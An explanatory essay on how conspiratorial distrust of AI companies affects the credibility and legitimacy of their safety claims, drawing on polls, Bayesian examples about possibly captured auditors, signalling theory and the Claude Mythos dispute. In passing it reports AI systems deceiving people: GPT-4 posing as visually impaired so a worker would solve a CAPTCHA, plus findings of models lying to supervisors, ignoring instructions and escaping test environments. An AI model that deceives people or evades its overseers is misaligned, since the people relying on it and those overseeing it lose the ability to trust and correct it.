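# How conspiratorial distrust of AI developers affects the legitimacy of safety claims

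## What conspiratorial distrust is, and how little AI developers are trusted

Companies that build artificial intelligence tell the public that their systems could do serious harm, and also that they are controlling the risk. Many people suspect a hidden motive behind one message or the other. Conspiratorial distrust means assuming there is a hidden plot and treating evidence against it as part of the plot. This matters for policy because outsiders learn much of what they know about the most capable AI systems from the companies that sell them, and an accurate report of a danger is of little use if readers think it is a trick.

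A handful of developers make most of these statements. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and presents itself as concerned above all with safety. Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook, builds its own models, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok.

Independent evaluators are organisations outside a developer that test its systems or examine its safety practices. METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task AI systems can finish on their own. Apollo Research tests whether AI systems deceive the people in charge of them. Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for studying how AI systems behave, and Goodfire, a company, studies the computations inside them. An embedded evaluator is one whose staff get continuing, employee-like access inside the developer. Governments also test models, through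 bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce.

### Two ways to doubt a test report

A safety claim is any public statement by a developer or regulator about how dangerous an AI system is or how well someone is handling the danger. An assurance is a claim that a risk is acceptably low or under control, and a warning is a claim that a risk is serious. Developers often issue both at once. For example, a developer may warn in a new model's report that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and then assure readers that the company's filters will prevent it.

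A person can doubt such a report without distrusting the company. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as a willingness to rely on a system, with positive expectations of it, even under uncertainty. It defines distrust as active suspicion, an expectation of unreliability, deception or harm. Someone who has never thought about OpenAI therefore neither trusts nor distrusts it.

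Suppose a company reports that its new model failed every test of whether it could carry out a cyberattack. Ana suspects that the company ran other tests and withheld the results, because it chooses what to publish and loses sales if the model looks dangerous. She would drop most of her suspicion if an evaluator with access to the full test logs reported that nothing was missing. She would hold it more firmly if a former employee produced an unpublished result. This is warranted distrust, which is proportionate to a source's incentives and record and would change if the evidence did.

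Ben's distrust of an AI company is conspiratorial. He believes that the company stages all its tests, and an evaluator's report does not change his mind because he thinks the evaluator is part of the deception. When the company publishes an embarrassing result, he thinks it did so to make its other results look honest.

Ana's distrust differs from Ben's because she can name a finding that would change her mind. The content of their beliefs is not enough to tell which distrust is conspiratorial. A conspiracy theory explains events as the result of a secret plot by powerful people with harmful aims, and it may be true or false. Ana's suspicion would become one if she concluded that several executives had agreed to hide a result they knew put customers at risk, and she might be right. Ben may have started from a real case of a rigged test. The difference between them can be hard to see from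 outside. If the evaluator depends on the company for its next contract, doubting its report is reasonable too, and if Ana has demanding standards, she may sound much like Ben.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the source is, and it can differ between claims from the same company. A reader might accept a developer's score on a public coding test, which anyone can rerun, but withhold trust from its statement that its internal safeguards work. A developer claims unverifiable authority if it asks to be believed about its safeguards because of who it is, when outsiders cannot check its grounds for the claim.

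Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that a body has the right to make a claim or decision, and that others should give that claim or decision weight. Accepting a body's legitimacy is different from believing what it says. A voter may think a regulator got a finding wrong and still accept that the regulator had the right to make it. A voter may also believe every number in a company's report but deny that the company should decide whether its model goes on sale.

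### Whether conspiracy theories are suspect as a class

Philosophers disagree about whether Ben's error lies in the kind of theory he holds. Generalists hold that conspiracy theories are suspect as a class, so a sensible person may discount one before examining its details. Particularists hold that people must judge each one on its evidence.

Brian Keeley's article *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), which started much of the modern debate, argues that no single feature would let anyone reject all conspiracy theories in advance, since some, such as Watergate, turned out to be true. But Keeley objected that as a theory ages and the expected evidence fails to appear, the believer has to enlarge the plot to explain why, adding journalists, then the police, then the courts. Eventually the theory requires distrust of so many people and institutions that the believer has little ground left for believing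 anything.

Keeley's argument distinguishes Ana's view of the test report from Ben's without a rule against conspiracy theories. A few people with a reason to keep quiet could withhold one result, but staging every test would require cooperation from the company's researchers, the outside evaluators, the government institutes that test the same model, and the rival companies that would profit from exposing the fraud.

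M R. X. Dentith, in *The Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* (2014), defends particularism. Dentith defines a conspiracy theory as any explanation that cites a conspiracy as a salient cause of an event. Political history is full of true conspiracy theories under this broad definition, so the label alone is no reason to dismiss an accusation. Quassim Cassam's *Conspiracy Theories* (2019) is closer to generalism. Cassam distinguishes ordinary accounts of plots from "Conspiracy Theories" with capital letters, which are speculative, contradict the obvious or official account, and work mainly as political propaganda.

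This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "conspiracy theory". If documents proved that a developer had hidden a test result, Dentith would call the accusation a well-supported conspiracy theory, while Cassam would say it was never a Conspiracy Theory. They still disagree about whether a new accusation against a developer should be presumed less credible before anyone examines the evidence. For AI companies, it seems better to take the particularist approach and judge each accusation on its evidence. These firms keep a great deal secret for ordinary commercial reasons, so concealment is not far-fetched, but it is not by itself a sign of a plot. However, this approach requires someone to check the evidence, which most of the public cannot do.

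### Three stories about hidden motives

The suspicions that circulate about AI safety fall roughly into three stories, and each has a modest version that needs no plot.

Some people dismiss AI companies' warnings as hype. *Why People Don't Trust AI and What to Do About It*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a modest version of this claim. It argues that leading AI companies have exaggerated the danger, for instance by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, to make their technology seem extraordinarily powerful, and that this hype has damaged trust in the field. A more pointed version adds regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are steered to serve the firms they should restrain. The claim that the companies privately agreed to frighten the public about a danger they know to be false is a conspiracy theory. Internal messages in which executives mocked their own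 warnings would support that theory, but the mere fact that a company profits from a warning would not, since people also profit from saying true things.

Another story is that developers' safety assurances hide something. In the milder version, companies know their systems are more dangerous than they admit and keep quiet to protect sales. In the stronger version, a few firms or their owners talk about safety to hide a plan to rule everyone else with AI. Unpublished test results could confirm the milder version but would do little to confirm the stronger one, which is a claim about what people intend.

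In the last story, the researchers and campaigners who warn about AI are a paid network speaking for a few rich donors or for a rival company. Part of this is public record, because Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has financed many AI safety groups and publishes its grants. Supporting the conspiracy theory would also require evidence that the money bought opinions the recipients did not already hold.

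The hype story and the hidden-danger story contradict each other, since a company cannot both exaggerate a given risk and conceal it. But a person who already assumes a hidden motive can move from one story to the other as a developer's announcements change, treating warnings as hype and assurances as concealment.

### What the polls found

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults published on 30 September, found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% answered "none at all" and 29% "not so much"). Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot.

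Low trust in a poll does not measure conspiracy belief. Ana and Ben would both answer "none at all", and so might someone who dislikes billionaires or fears for their job. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) has the same limit. On 13 November, the polling firm asked Americans to rate the trustworthiness of the heads of major AI companies, but not to explain their ratings. Psychologists have built separate scales to measure belief in AI conspiracies.

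CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked more directly about motives. On 13–15 May they asked 2,064 American adults what AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use for, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. 78% said to "give themselves more power", and the same share said to replace human workers. But 71% also said to make scientific and medical advancements, and 68% to make people's tasks easier. At least 49% must therefore have said yes to both power and science. So about half the country or more credits the companies with both a selfish aim and a useful one. That seems closer to a common view of big business than to belief in a plot, and wanting power is not the same as secretly planning to do harm.

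Distrust of the companies' leaders has not made most Americans dismiss the danger as hype. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. By the same arithmetic, at least 47% had that concern and little or no trust in the people running the companies. Respondents were more often worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents (33%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) likewise reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they want development slowed but not stopped. The polls cannot show whether people's fear came from the companies' warnings.

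Support for outside rules is high, though the figure depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% against. In a summer 2026 poll of 1,088 people by CNBC and Generation Lab, 36% thought an independent expert body should set the rules for AI (Lahiri, 2026, *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*), and another 40% wanted the US government to regulate it (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). The two polls are compatible because the second question was about who should write the rules, and people can agree that developers should meet outside standards while disagreeing about who should set them.

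The same poll asked whom respondents trusted to act responsibly on AI, and a majority distrusted each of the nine executives listed. Lahiri reports that distrust was lowest for Satya Nadella of Microsoft, at 65%, and highest for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, at 81%. Wilkins gives 69% for OpenAI's Sam Altman. Around 75% distrusted Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, so the company's emphasis on safety had evidently not won him any advantage. These figures should be read with care because every respondent was between 18 and 34, which Wilkins makes clear and Lahiri does not. Nadella's 65% distrust and 35% trust also add up to 100%, which suggests that the poll had no option for respondents who didn't know who an executive was.

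Young adults seem to be losing trust faster than others. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a yearly survey with Bentley University, found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share fell from 30% to 20%, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, so it measures trust in developers less directly than Quinnipiac's does.

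Opinions of AI companies also differ by party, more on some questions than on others. In the yearly ranking of company reputations by Axios and the pollster Harris, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). Suspicion of the companies' motives differs less by party. In the CBS poll from May, 83% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans said the companies wanted more power for themselves.

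Britons hold similar views. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five are not fans of the AI giants, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* In a nationally representative 2025 poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*. In further results reposted by the blog mr-branding (2025), 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public's interest.

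People still use the products. University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that 66% of more than 48,000 people surveyed in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 used AI with some regularity, and 46% were willing to trust it. Pessianzadeh and colleagues analyzed 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI from late 2022 to mid-2025 and found slightly more trust than distrust. This need not conflict with the polls about executives, because a person can rely on a chatbot for homework and still disbelieve what its maker says about catastrophe. Most of the reasons given in the posts came from personal experience, and one sample post expressing distrust complained that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had started working badly.

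Many people also doubt governments' handling of AI, which matters for any plan to have governments vouch for the companies. In the CBS poll from May, 67% of Americans doubted that US government policy would make sure that people use AI appropriately. 52% of Republicans expected that it would, compared with 20% of Democrats. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), from a survey on 17–23 February, describes this partisan split as a reversal, so answers to such questions probably depend partly on who holds the White House.

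Trust in official information has dropped more generally. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about health care fell from 26% in 2024 to 16%. The poll interviewed 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August (AP-NORC, *State of the facts 2026*, 2026) and did not ask about AI.

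In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 59% of people did not trust the government, and 84% feared that it would put its partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest when regulating AI. *Great public expectations* (Parker, 2025), written for the institute, pointed out that the Labour government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models but had yet to propose them eighteen months after its election. In Australia, Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), research for a campaign for safer AI, found that only 9% of people had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. After reading basic information about them, most thought they could be effective steps.

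## How distrust changes what a safety claim can tell people

People who distrust AI companies may read that a new model is safe and believe almost exactly what they believed before. If a reader thinks the company would have made the same claim about a dangerous model, then by the laws of probability, the claim is almost no evidence that the model is safe. A reader can therefore be unmoved by it without being stubborn or reasoning badly.

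### What makes a statement evidence

A statement is evidence for a claim only if someone is more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the chance of hearing the statement if the claim is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if the claim is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, the listener multiplies their prior odds that the claim is true by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the statement carries no information about the claim.

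In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a new AI model is safe, which is odds of 2.33 to 1. The company then announces that the model is safe. The reader estimates that a company would say this 99% of the time about a safe model and 90% of the time about an unsafe one. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of 0.99 to 0.90, which is 1.1, gives 2.57 to 1, so the reader's belief rises from 70% to 72%. The reader need not think the company is lying, since its tests may have missed a problem.

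Bad news from the same company would change the reader's belief much more. On these assumptions, the company withholds a safety claim from only 1% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. If it withholds one from this model, the reader's belief that the model is safe should fall to 19%. Someone who thinks that companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products would instead learn little from warnings.

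### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the listener cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes how much such a message can convey when the sender knows more than the receiver and wants something different. The sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. A company that knew its model's exact accident risk might tell the public only that the risk was "low". The closer the two sides' interests, the more the message can convey. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024), the sender can reveal everything if their interests are identical, but if their interests are directly opposed, the receiver does no better than if the message were meaningless.

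AI companies' interests only partly match the public's, because companies want to avoid a catastrophe but also want sales. Readers can learn something from executives' safety claims, even without evidence, if they believe executives fear a disaster as much as everyone else does, but not if they think executives would profit from one. Distrust can also sustain itself. If the public ignores everything companies say about safety, companies gain nothing by choosing their words accurately, and if they choose their words carelessly, the public is right to ignore them. This outcome is possible in any cheap-talk game, even when both sides want the same thing.

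Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Suspicion is useful under verifiable disclosure because readers can take a company's silence as a sign of a bad test result if the company could easily have proved a good one. This pushes companies with good results to publish them. Most statements about a developer's internal safeguards seem closer to cheap talk, although false statements to regulators or investors can bring penalties.

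A sender can also make a message believable by putting money or effort behind it. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, used the example of education. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but if studying is easier for able people, a diploma can reveal ability even if the applicant learned nothing useful. Macmillan's *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems*, a textbook chapter, explains that a signal has to be easier or cheaper for some types of sender than for others, so expense alone is not enough. A long, glossy safety report costs about the same to produce for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so it is weak evidence of safety. A binding promise to pay for any damage the model causes is stronger evidence because it would cost the maker of a dangerous model much more, provided the company could pay.

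Insurance can work similarly, because an insurer bets its own money on the quality of the products it covers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a growing market for such policies in AI, but finds that they cover only small and medium accidents. They are therefore little help to someone worried about a catastrophe.

### An auditor who may be captured

The company could instead ask an outside auditor to test the model. In the invented example, without the company's announcement, the reader again starts with a 70% belief that the model is safe. An honest auditor passes 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and raises the reader's belief to 96%.

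Now suppose the reader suspects that the company has captured the auditor, who would then pass any model. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models an observer who does not know whether an instrument is reliable or is a randomiser, which gives positive reports at a fixed rate whatever the truth. A captured auditor is the extreme case, a randomiser whose reports are always positive. If the reader thinks capture is 50% likely, the chance of a pass is the average of the chances under an honest auditor and a captured one. For a safe model that is half of 0.95 plus half of 1, or 0.975. For an unsafe model it is half of 0.10 plus half of 1, or 0.55. The ratio between the two chances drops from 9.5 to 1.8, so a pass now raises the reader's belief that the model is safe only to 80.5%.

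| What the reader learns | Chance if the model is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it is safe (from 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company says "safe" | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 72% |
| Pass from an honest auditor | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 96% |
| Pass from an auditor 50% likely to be captured | 0.975 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 80.5% |
| Pass from an auditor 90% likely to be captured | 0.995 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 72% |
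| Two passes, auditors in one suspected network (50%) | 0.951 | 0.505 | 1.9 | 81.5% |
| Two passes, each auditor's capture a separate matter (50%) | 0.951 | 0.303 | 3.1 | 88% |

If people think there is a 90% chance that the auditor is captured, the audit gives them no more evidence than the company's own word, even if the auditor is in fact honest. A suspected 10% chance of capture still cuts the ratio almost in half, from 9.5 to 5.

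Hiring a second auditor helps much less if the reader suspects that both belong to the same network. Bovens and Hartmann proved that a second positive report from the same instrument of uncertain reliability still adds some support, but in this example it adds only one percentage point. A captured network would pass the model every time, so the reader's belief cannot rise above about 82%, however many of its members approve the model. A pass from a second auditor outside the network raises belief to 88%, because the company would have had to corrupt each auditor separately. So a developer may gain more from one evaluator with no ties to the first than from several who share its funders and personal connections.

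A report also changes what the reader thinks of its source. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares ways of revising belief in a claim and trust in its source together, and cites experiments in which ordinary people did something similar in simple scenarios. In the invented example, a pass raises the reader's suspicion that the auditor is captured from 50% to 59%, because a captured auditor was more likely to give one. A failing grade removes that suspicion completely, because only an honest auditor would issue it. Belief in the model's safety then falls to 11.5%, the same level it would have reached if the reader had never suspected the auditor.

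### How a denial becomes proof

All of this describes someone like Ana, but Ben goes further. When the company denies staging its tests, he takes the denial as proof that it did. Philosophers call a belief self-sealing when its holder treats evidence against it as evidence for it, or explains all such evidence away. Keeley's 1999 article noted how odd this is, but defended part of it. Unlike neutrinos, conspirators try to avoid detection. Richard Nixon obstructed the Watergate investigation, so anyone who had dropped the theory at the first contrary evidence would have dropped it too soon.

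*Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation* (Napolitano, 2021) uses probability to limit this defence. If a guilty company and an innocent one would be equally likely to produce the evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1 and Ben may ignore the evidence. Napolitano finds it hard to see how such evidence could support the claim of a plot. That seems slightly too strong. Suppose a guilty company always denies the charge, while an innocent one denies it nine times in ten and otherwise doesn't reply. A denial should then raise a 10% suspicion to 11%, which is still far from proof.

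A person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The outcomes therefore cannot all strengthen the belief. If a denial makes the plot seem even slightly more likely, the lack of a denial must make it seem less likely. Someone who would count denial, silence and confession all as signs of the plot is no longer learning from any of them.

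Napolitano also points out that only vague accusations can survive any evidence. "The AI companies are hiding something" fits any discovery because it predicts nothing in particular. "The company deleted the results of a weapons test in March" predicts a gap in the test logs, so an evaluator who found the logs complete would have evidence against it. Ben could reply that someone forged the logs, but he would be changing his theory after the fact. Napolitano thinks "conspiracy theory" should refer to this way of protecting a belief from evidence, so the same accusation could be a conspiracy theory for Ben and an ordinary suspicion for Ana.

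### From the developer to the evaluator to the regulator

A favourable report on a distrusted company makes the report's author look suspicious too. Any test of a belief relies on side assumptions, which philosophers of science call auxiliary hypotheses. Gershman (2019) describes how, when an observation contradicts a belief, people can doubt one of these assumptions instead of the belief. *Bayesian Belief Protection* (Poth and Dolega, 2022) applies this idea to conspiracy theories. An evaluator's favourable report counts against a conspiracy theory about a company only if the evaluator is honest. A believer who reads the report has to lose some confidence in either the theory or the evaluator, and should lose more in whichever they were less sure of.

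Even when people reason correctly, a favorable report can lower their trust in the evaluator much more than their suspicion of the company. In an invented example, Ben is 90% sure that the company stages its tests, and he gives the evaluator a 50% chance of being honest. An honest evaluator would expose the staging, and a captured one would always call the tests genuine. The evaluator reports that they are genuine. By Bayes' rule, Ben's belief in the staging should fall from 90% to 82%, and his trust in the evaluator from 50% to 9%. Ana reads the same report and starts with the same view of the evaluator, but only a 10% suspicion of staging. By the same rule, her suspicion should fall to 5% and her trust in the evaluator only to 47%.

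A government institute then repeats the check and agrees with the evaluator. If Ben gives the institute a separate 50% chance of being honest, his belief in the staging should fall to 69%, and his trust in the institute to 15%. If two more such bodies agreed, his belief should fall to 36%. This calculation quantifies Keeley's objection to ever-growing plots. Keeley's example was a theory about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. At first, the theory accused only some agents of the federal firearms bureau and their superiors of hiding that they had known of the attack in advance. When the FBI investigated and reported no such plot, believers had to add the FBI to it.

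Ben can avoid this decline by assuming that a single network controls everyone who might check. Then only the first report changes his estimate, which stays at 82% however many others agree. But he should have thought such a network very unlikely at the start, because it would have to control so many separate bodies. Poth and Dolega argue that protecting a belief this way need not break Bayes' rule at any single step. In their view, irrational conspiracy believers go wrong by never settling on a stable and well-confirmed set of beliefs.

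### What a careful firm loses

If the public discounts every company's assurances equally, a developer that tests its model for months gains no more trust than one that barely tests, but still pays for the testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, warns that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

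Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car. When buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, they offer one price for both, and owners of good cars have little reason to sell. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) simulated such a market with high- and low-quality AI systems and varied how much users could learn about them. Even a simple badge could reduce harmful use if its low-accuracy labels reliably marked the low-quality systems. But accuracy on everyday tasks is much easier to certify than protection against a rare disaster, and users would have to trust whoever awarded the badge.

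An industry's shared reputation can also weaken the incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that customers can judge an industry or a firm more easily than an individual product, so careless firms can benefit from careful firms' good reputation. A bad accident at one firm also hurts the reputation of the others. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry.

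*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical game between users and AI developers to show where blanket distrust can lead. Developers choose whether to pay to make their AI safe, and users choose whether to adopt it and how often to pay to check it. If users never adopt anything, developers lose whatever they spend on safety and lose nothing by skipping it. If users adopt everything without checking, developers benefit from safety only when the penalty for unsafe AI is larger than the cost of making it safe. Users who check and leave after finding a problem limit an unsafe developer to one round of revenue.

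Bashir and colleagues found that when users and developers copied whatever had worked for others over many rounds, the game settled into one of three states. In the first, nobody used AI, and developers made it unsafe. In the second, nearly everyone used unsafe AI. In the third, AI was both safe and widely used, but this happened only when penalties exceeded the cost of safety and users could afford to check at least occasionally. That outcome depends on users like Ana. The game assumes that users who check can tell whether the AI is safe, which no ordinary person can do for a catastrophic risk.

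*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which uses similar methods, models users who base their trust on how well regulators do their job. In the model, this led to effective regulation and trustworthy AI, provided that regulating did not cost too much. People who assume that every regulator is captured give regulators no such incentive to do their job well, because they would distrust a good regulator as much as a bad one.

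### Calling criticism a conspiracy theory

A company can also dismiss legitimate criticism by calling it conspiratorial. Suppose Ana discovers that an evaluator's director owns shares in the developer, and asks to see the full test logs. The company dismisses her complaint as a conspiracy theory. This response gives no evidence that she is wrong, since the company could say the same about a true accusation as easily as a false one. It also treats her complaint as impossible to check, although anyone could check it.

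Some philosophers who favour a neutral definition of "conspiracy theory" fear that the insulting sense helps powerful people get away with real plots. Napolitano replies that this fear lacks evidence, and cites research by Wood (2016) suggesting that the label does not reduce people's belief in a theory. But the label can do harm even if it persuades nobody, because the company has avoided answering the question. It may also backfire, because a company with complete logs could have shown them, so Ana now has slightly more reason to think that something is missing.

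### Truth, credibility and legitimacy

Distrust doesn't affect whether a safety claim is true, but it does affect the claim's credibility, meaning how much it should change the beliefs of someone who knows only what the reader knows. Suppose a hospital requires 90% confidence that an AI model is safe before using it. It would accept the model in the invented example if it trusted the audit the model had passed (96% confidence), but would reject the same model if it thought the auditor was 50% likely to be captured (80.5%). If the model is in fact safe, rejecting it deprives the hospital's patients of the benefit.

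A 96% probability that the model is safe still leaves roughly a one in 25 chance that it is unsafe. Legitimacy also depends on who has the right to accept that risk on other people's behalf, which an auditor's estimate of the risk can't establish.

People can also accept safety claims on weaker grounds than they realise. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that claims about the safety of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came to seem acceptable because of the practices developers built around tools such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. These tools test systems imperfectly and cannot guarantee safety, so some doubt about the claims is reasonable. Spelda and Stritecky also found that the practices fell short in diversity and participation, which more accurate tests would not fix.

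## The view that safety warnings serve the companies

Some critics think that AI companies gain from frightening people and that the public should therefore discount their warnings as heavily as their assurances. Many of these critics are researchers, security engineers and journalists who think commercial interests shape which dangers a company talks about, and how dramatically, but do not believe in a plot. Others, including the US president, have called the warnings a hoax or a conspiracy.

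### How a warning could pay

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction also promotes the technology's extraordinary power. A model capable of wiping out humanity could presumably also do routine work for a company. Critics can add to this effect by accident. Pluralistic's *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* borrows the technology critic Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's own boast. For example, people who accused Facebook of hacking its users' brains were also telling advertisers that Facebook's ads worked.

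Companies can make a frightening story more impressive by leaving things out. GPT-4's system card, a report OpenAI voluntarily published with the model in 2023, described how GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, by pretending to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) objects that the card omitted the prompts and human interventions behind the episode, and suggests that such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy". *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) makes a similar complaint about more recent testing failures at leading AI companies. It blames faulty test environments, which years-old security standards would have prevented, rather than models outsmarting their developers. A story about an escape is better publicity than an admission that the company configured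 its network badly, because it makes the model look clever rather than the company careless.

Anthropic has put the warning into an advertisement. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a July 2026 commercial about asking the "hard questions" about AI. An ad like this seems to sell the company's character more than the model's power, by presenting Anthropic as the developer that worries about the risks.

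The argument that safety warnings are advertising fits some warnings better than others. A bank might well pay for a model that can hack well enough to find the bank's own weak points. The bank would have much less use for a model that lies to its supervisors or ignores instructions, but developers publish findings of that kind too.

Other critics are less concerned that safety warnings help sales than that they distract from existing harms. An opinion essay in Scientific American argued that AI companies' talk of threats to humanity's survival steers regulators toward imaginary scenarios and away from real harms. It dismissed the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 as toothless. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the same charge against Anthropic in the institute's *AI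 company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She says that from its first safety policy the company focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing chatbots, which criminals have already used to commit fraud and steal Mexican government data. In a later interview listed by the institute, she distinguished real safety concerns from extinction claims that she considers unsubstantiated.

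If the companies have been trying to distract the public, they have had little success. In the Quinnipiac poll, more Americans worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own. The argument that warnings distract is more plausible for legislators, who can pass only a limited number of AI laws in a session.

According to the capture argument, frightening the public about AI leads to rules that only large firms can meet. Suppose a law makes every developer pay $20 million a year for audits. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on audits, but a start-up with $20 million would spend all of it and have to close. The large company might therefore welcome the law despite the expense. Legislators can avoid this by exempting small developers, but a large company helping to draft the law has no reason to suggest an exemption.

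Critics disagree about whether the companies want to invite regulation or avoid it. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that executives' talk of danger keeps regulators away. Both views could be true if the companies want only a few rules that they design themselves. A critic who suspects regulatory capture should therefore say which rule the company wants.

### Capture without a plot

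Firms can steer regulation without any secret agreement. An official may go easy on a company that might hire them later, and a reporter on a deadline may quote the executive who answers the phone. Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to catalogue such influences in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a study presented at a conference in June 2026.

Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. From these discussions and earlier research, the team drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories:

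- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who move between government and the companies
- market influence, such as a dominant firm setting the industry's standards
- elusion of law, such as ignoring copyright or privacy rules
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or hyping a technology.

Two team members then independently labelled each of 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. The team found 249 instances of capture across 89 of the 100 articles.

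Reports of such conduct are common in news about AI policy, but these numbers do not measure how much capture there is. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they cannot show whether any mechanism changed a regulation. The labels also required a lot of interpretation. The two annotators initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled their differences by discussion. Lobbying came up in 40% of the forum articles, which people had collected because they were about regulation and capture, but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. The study also uses "capture" broadly enough to include breaking copyright law, which is wrong but does not necessarily mean that a company has steered a regulator.

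The study gives less support to the idea that companies use fear to get the rules they want. Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments that accompanied capture and found 11 recurring ones in 49 articles. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is needless red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness were also frequent. None of the 11 was a warning that AI itself is dangerous. At least until early 2025, the companies and their allies seem to have influenced policy mainly by arguing against rules. People therefore have good reason to watch their lobbying, but little reason to think that the warnings were part of it.

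### The Mythos dispute

On 7 April 2026, an announcement by Anthropic set off most of these arguments at once. Anthropic (2026) said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it to the public. Instead, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

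An editorial republished by Bloomberg Government as *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Claude Mythos as public-spirited. Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, considered it fear-based marketing. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and then offering to sell people a shelter for $100 million. OpenAI later restricted access to a cybersecurity tool of its own, which makes it hard for Altman to maintain that restricting a dangerous tool is always marketing. This doesn't prove Anthropic was sincere, since OpenAI could have been copying a sales tactic that worked.

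Another complaint was about who was included. Scorah and Petras (2026) argued in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* that workers and watchdogs needed to be involved too. This objection holds even if the warning was entirely true.

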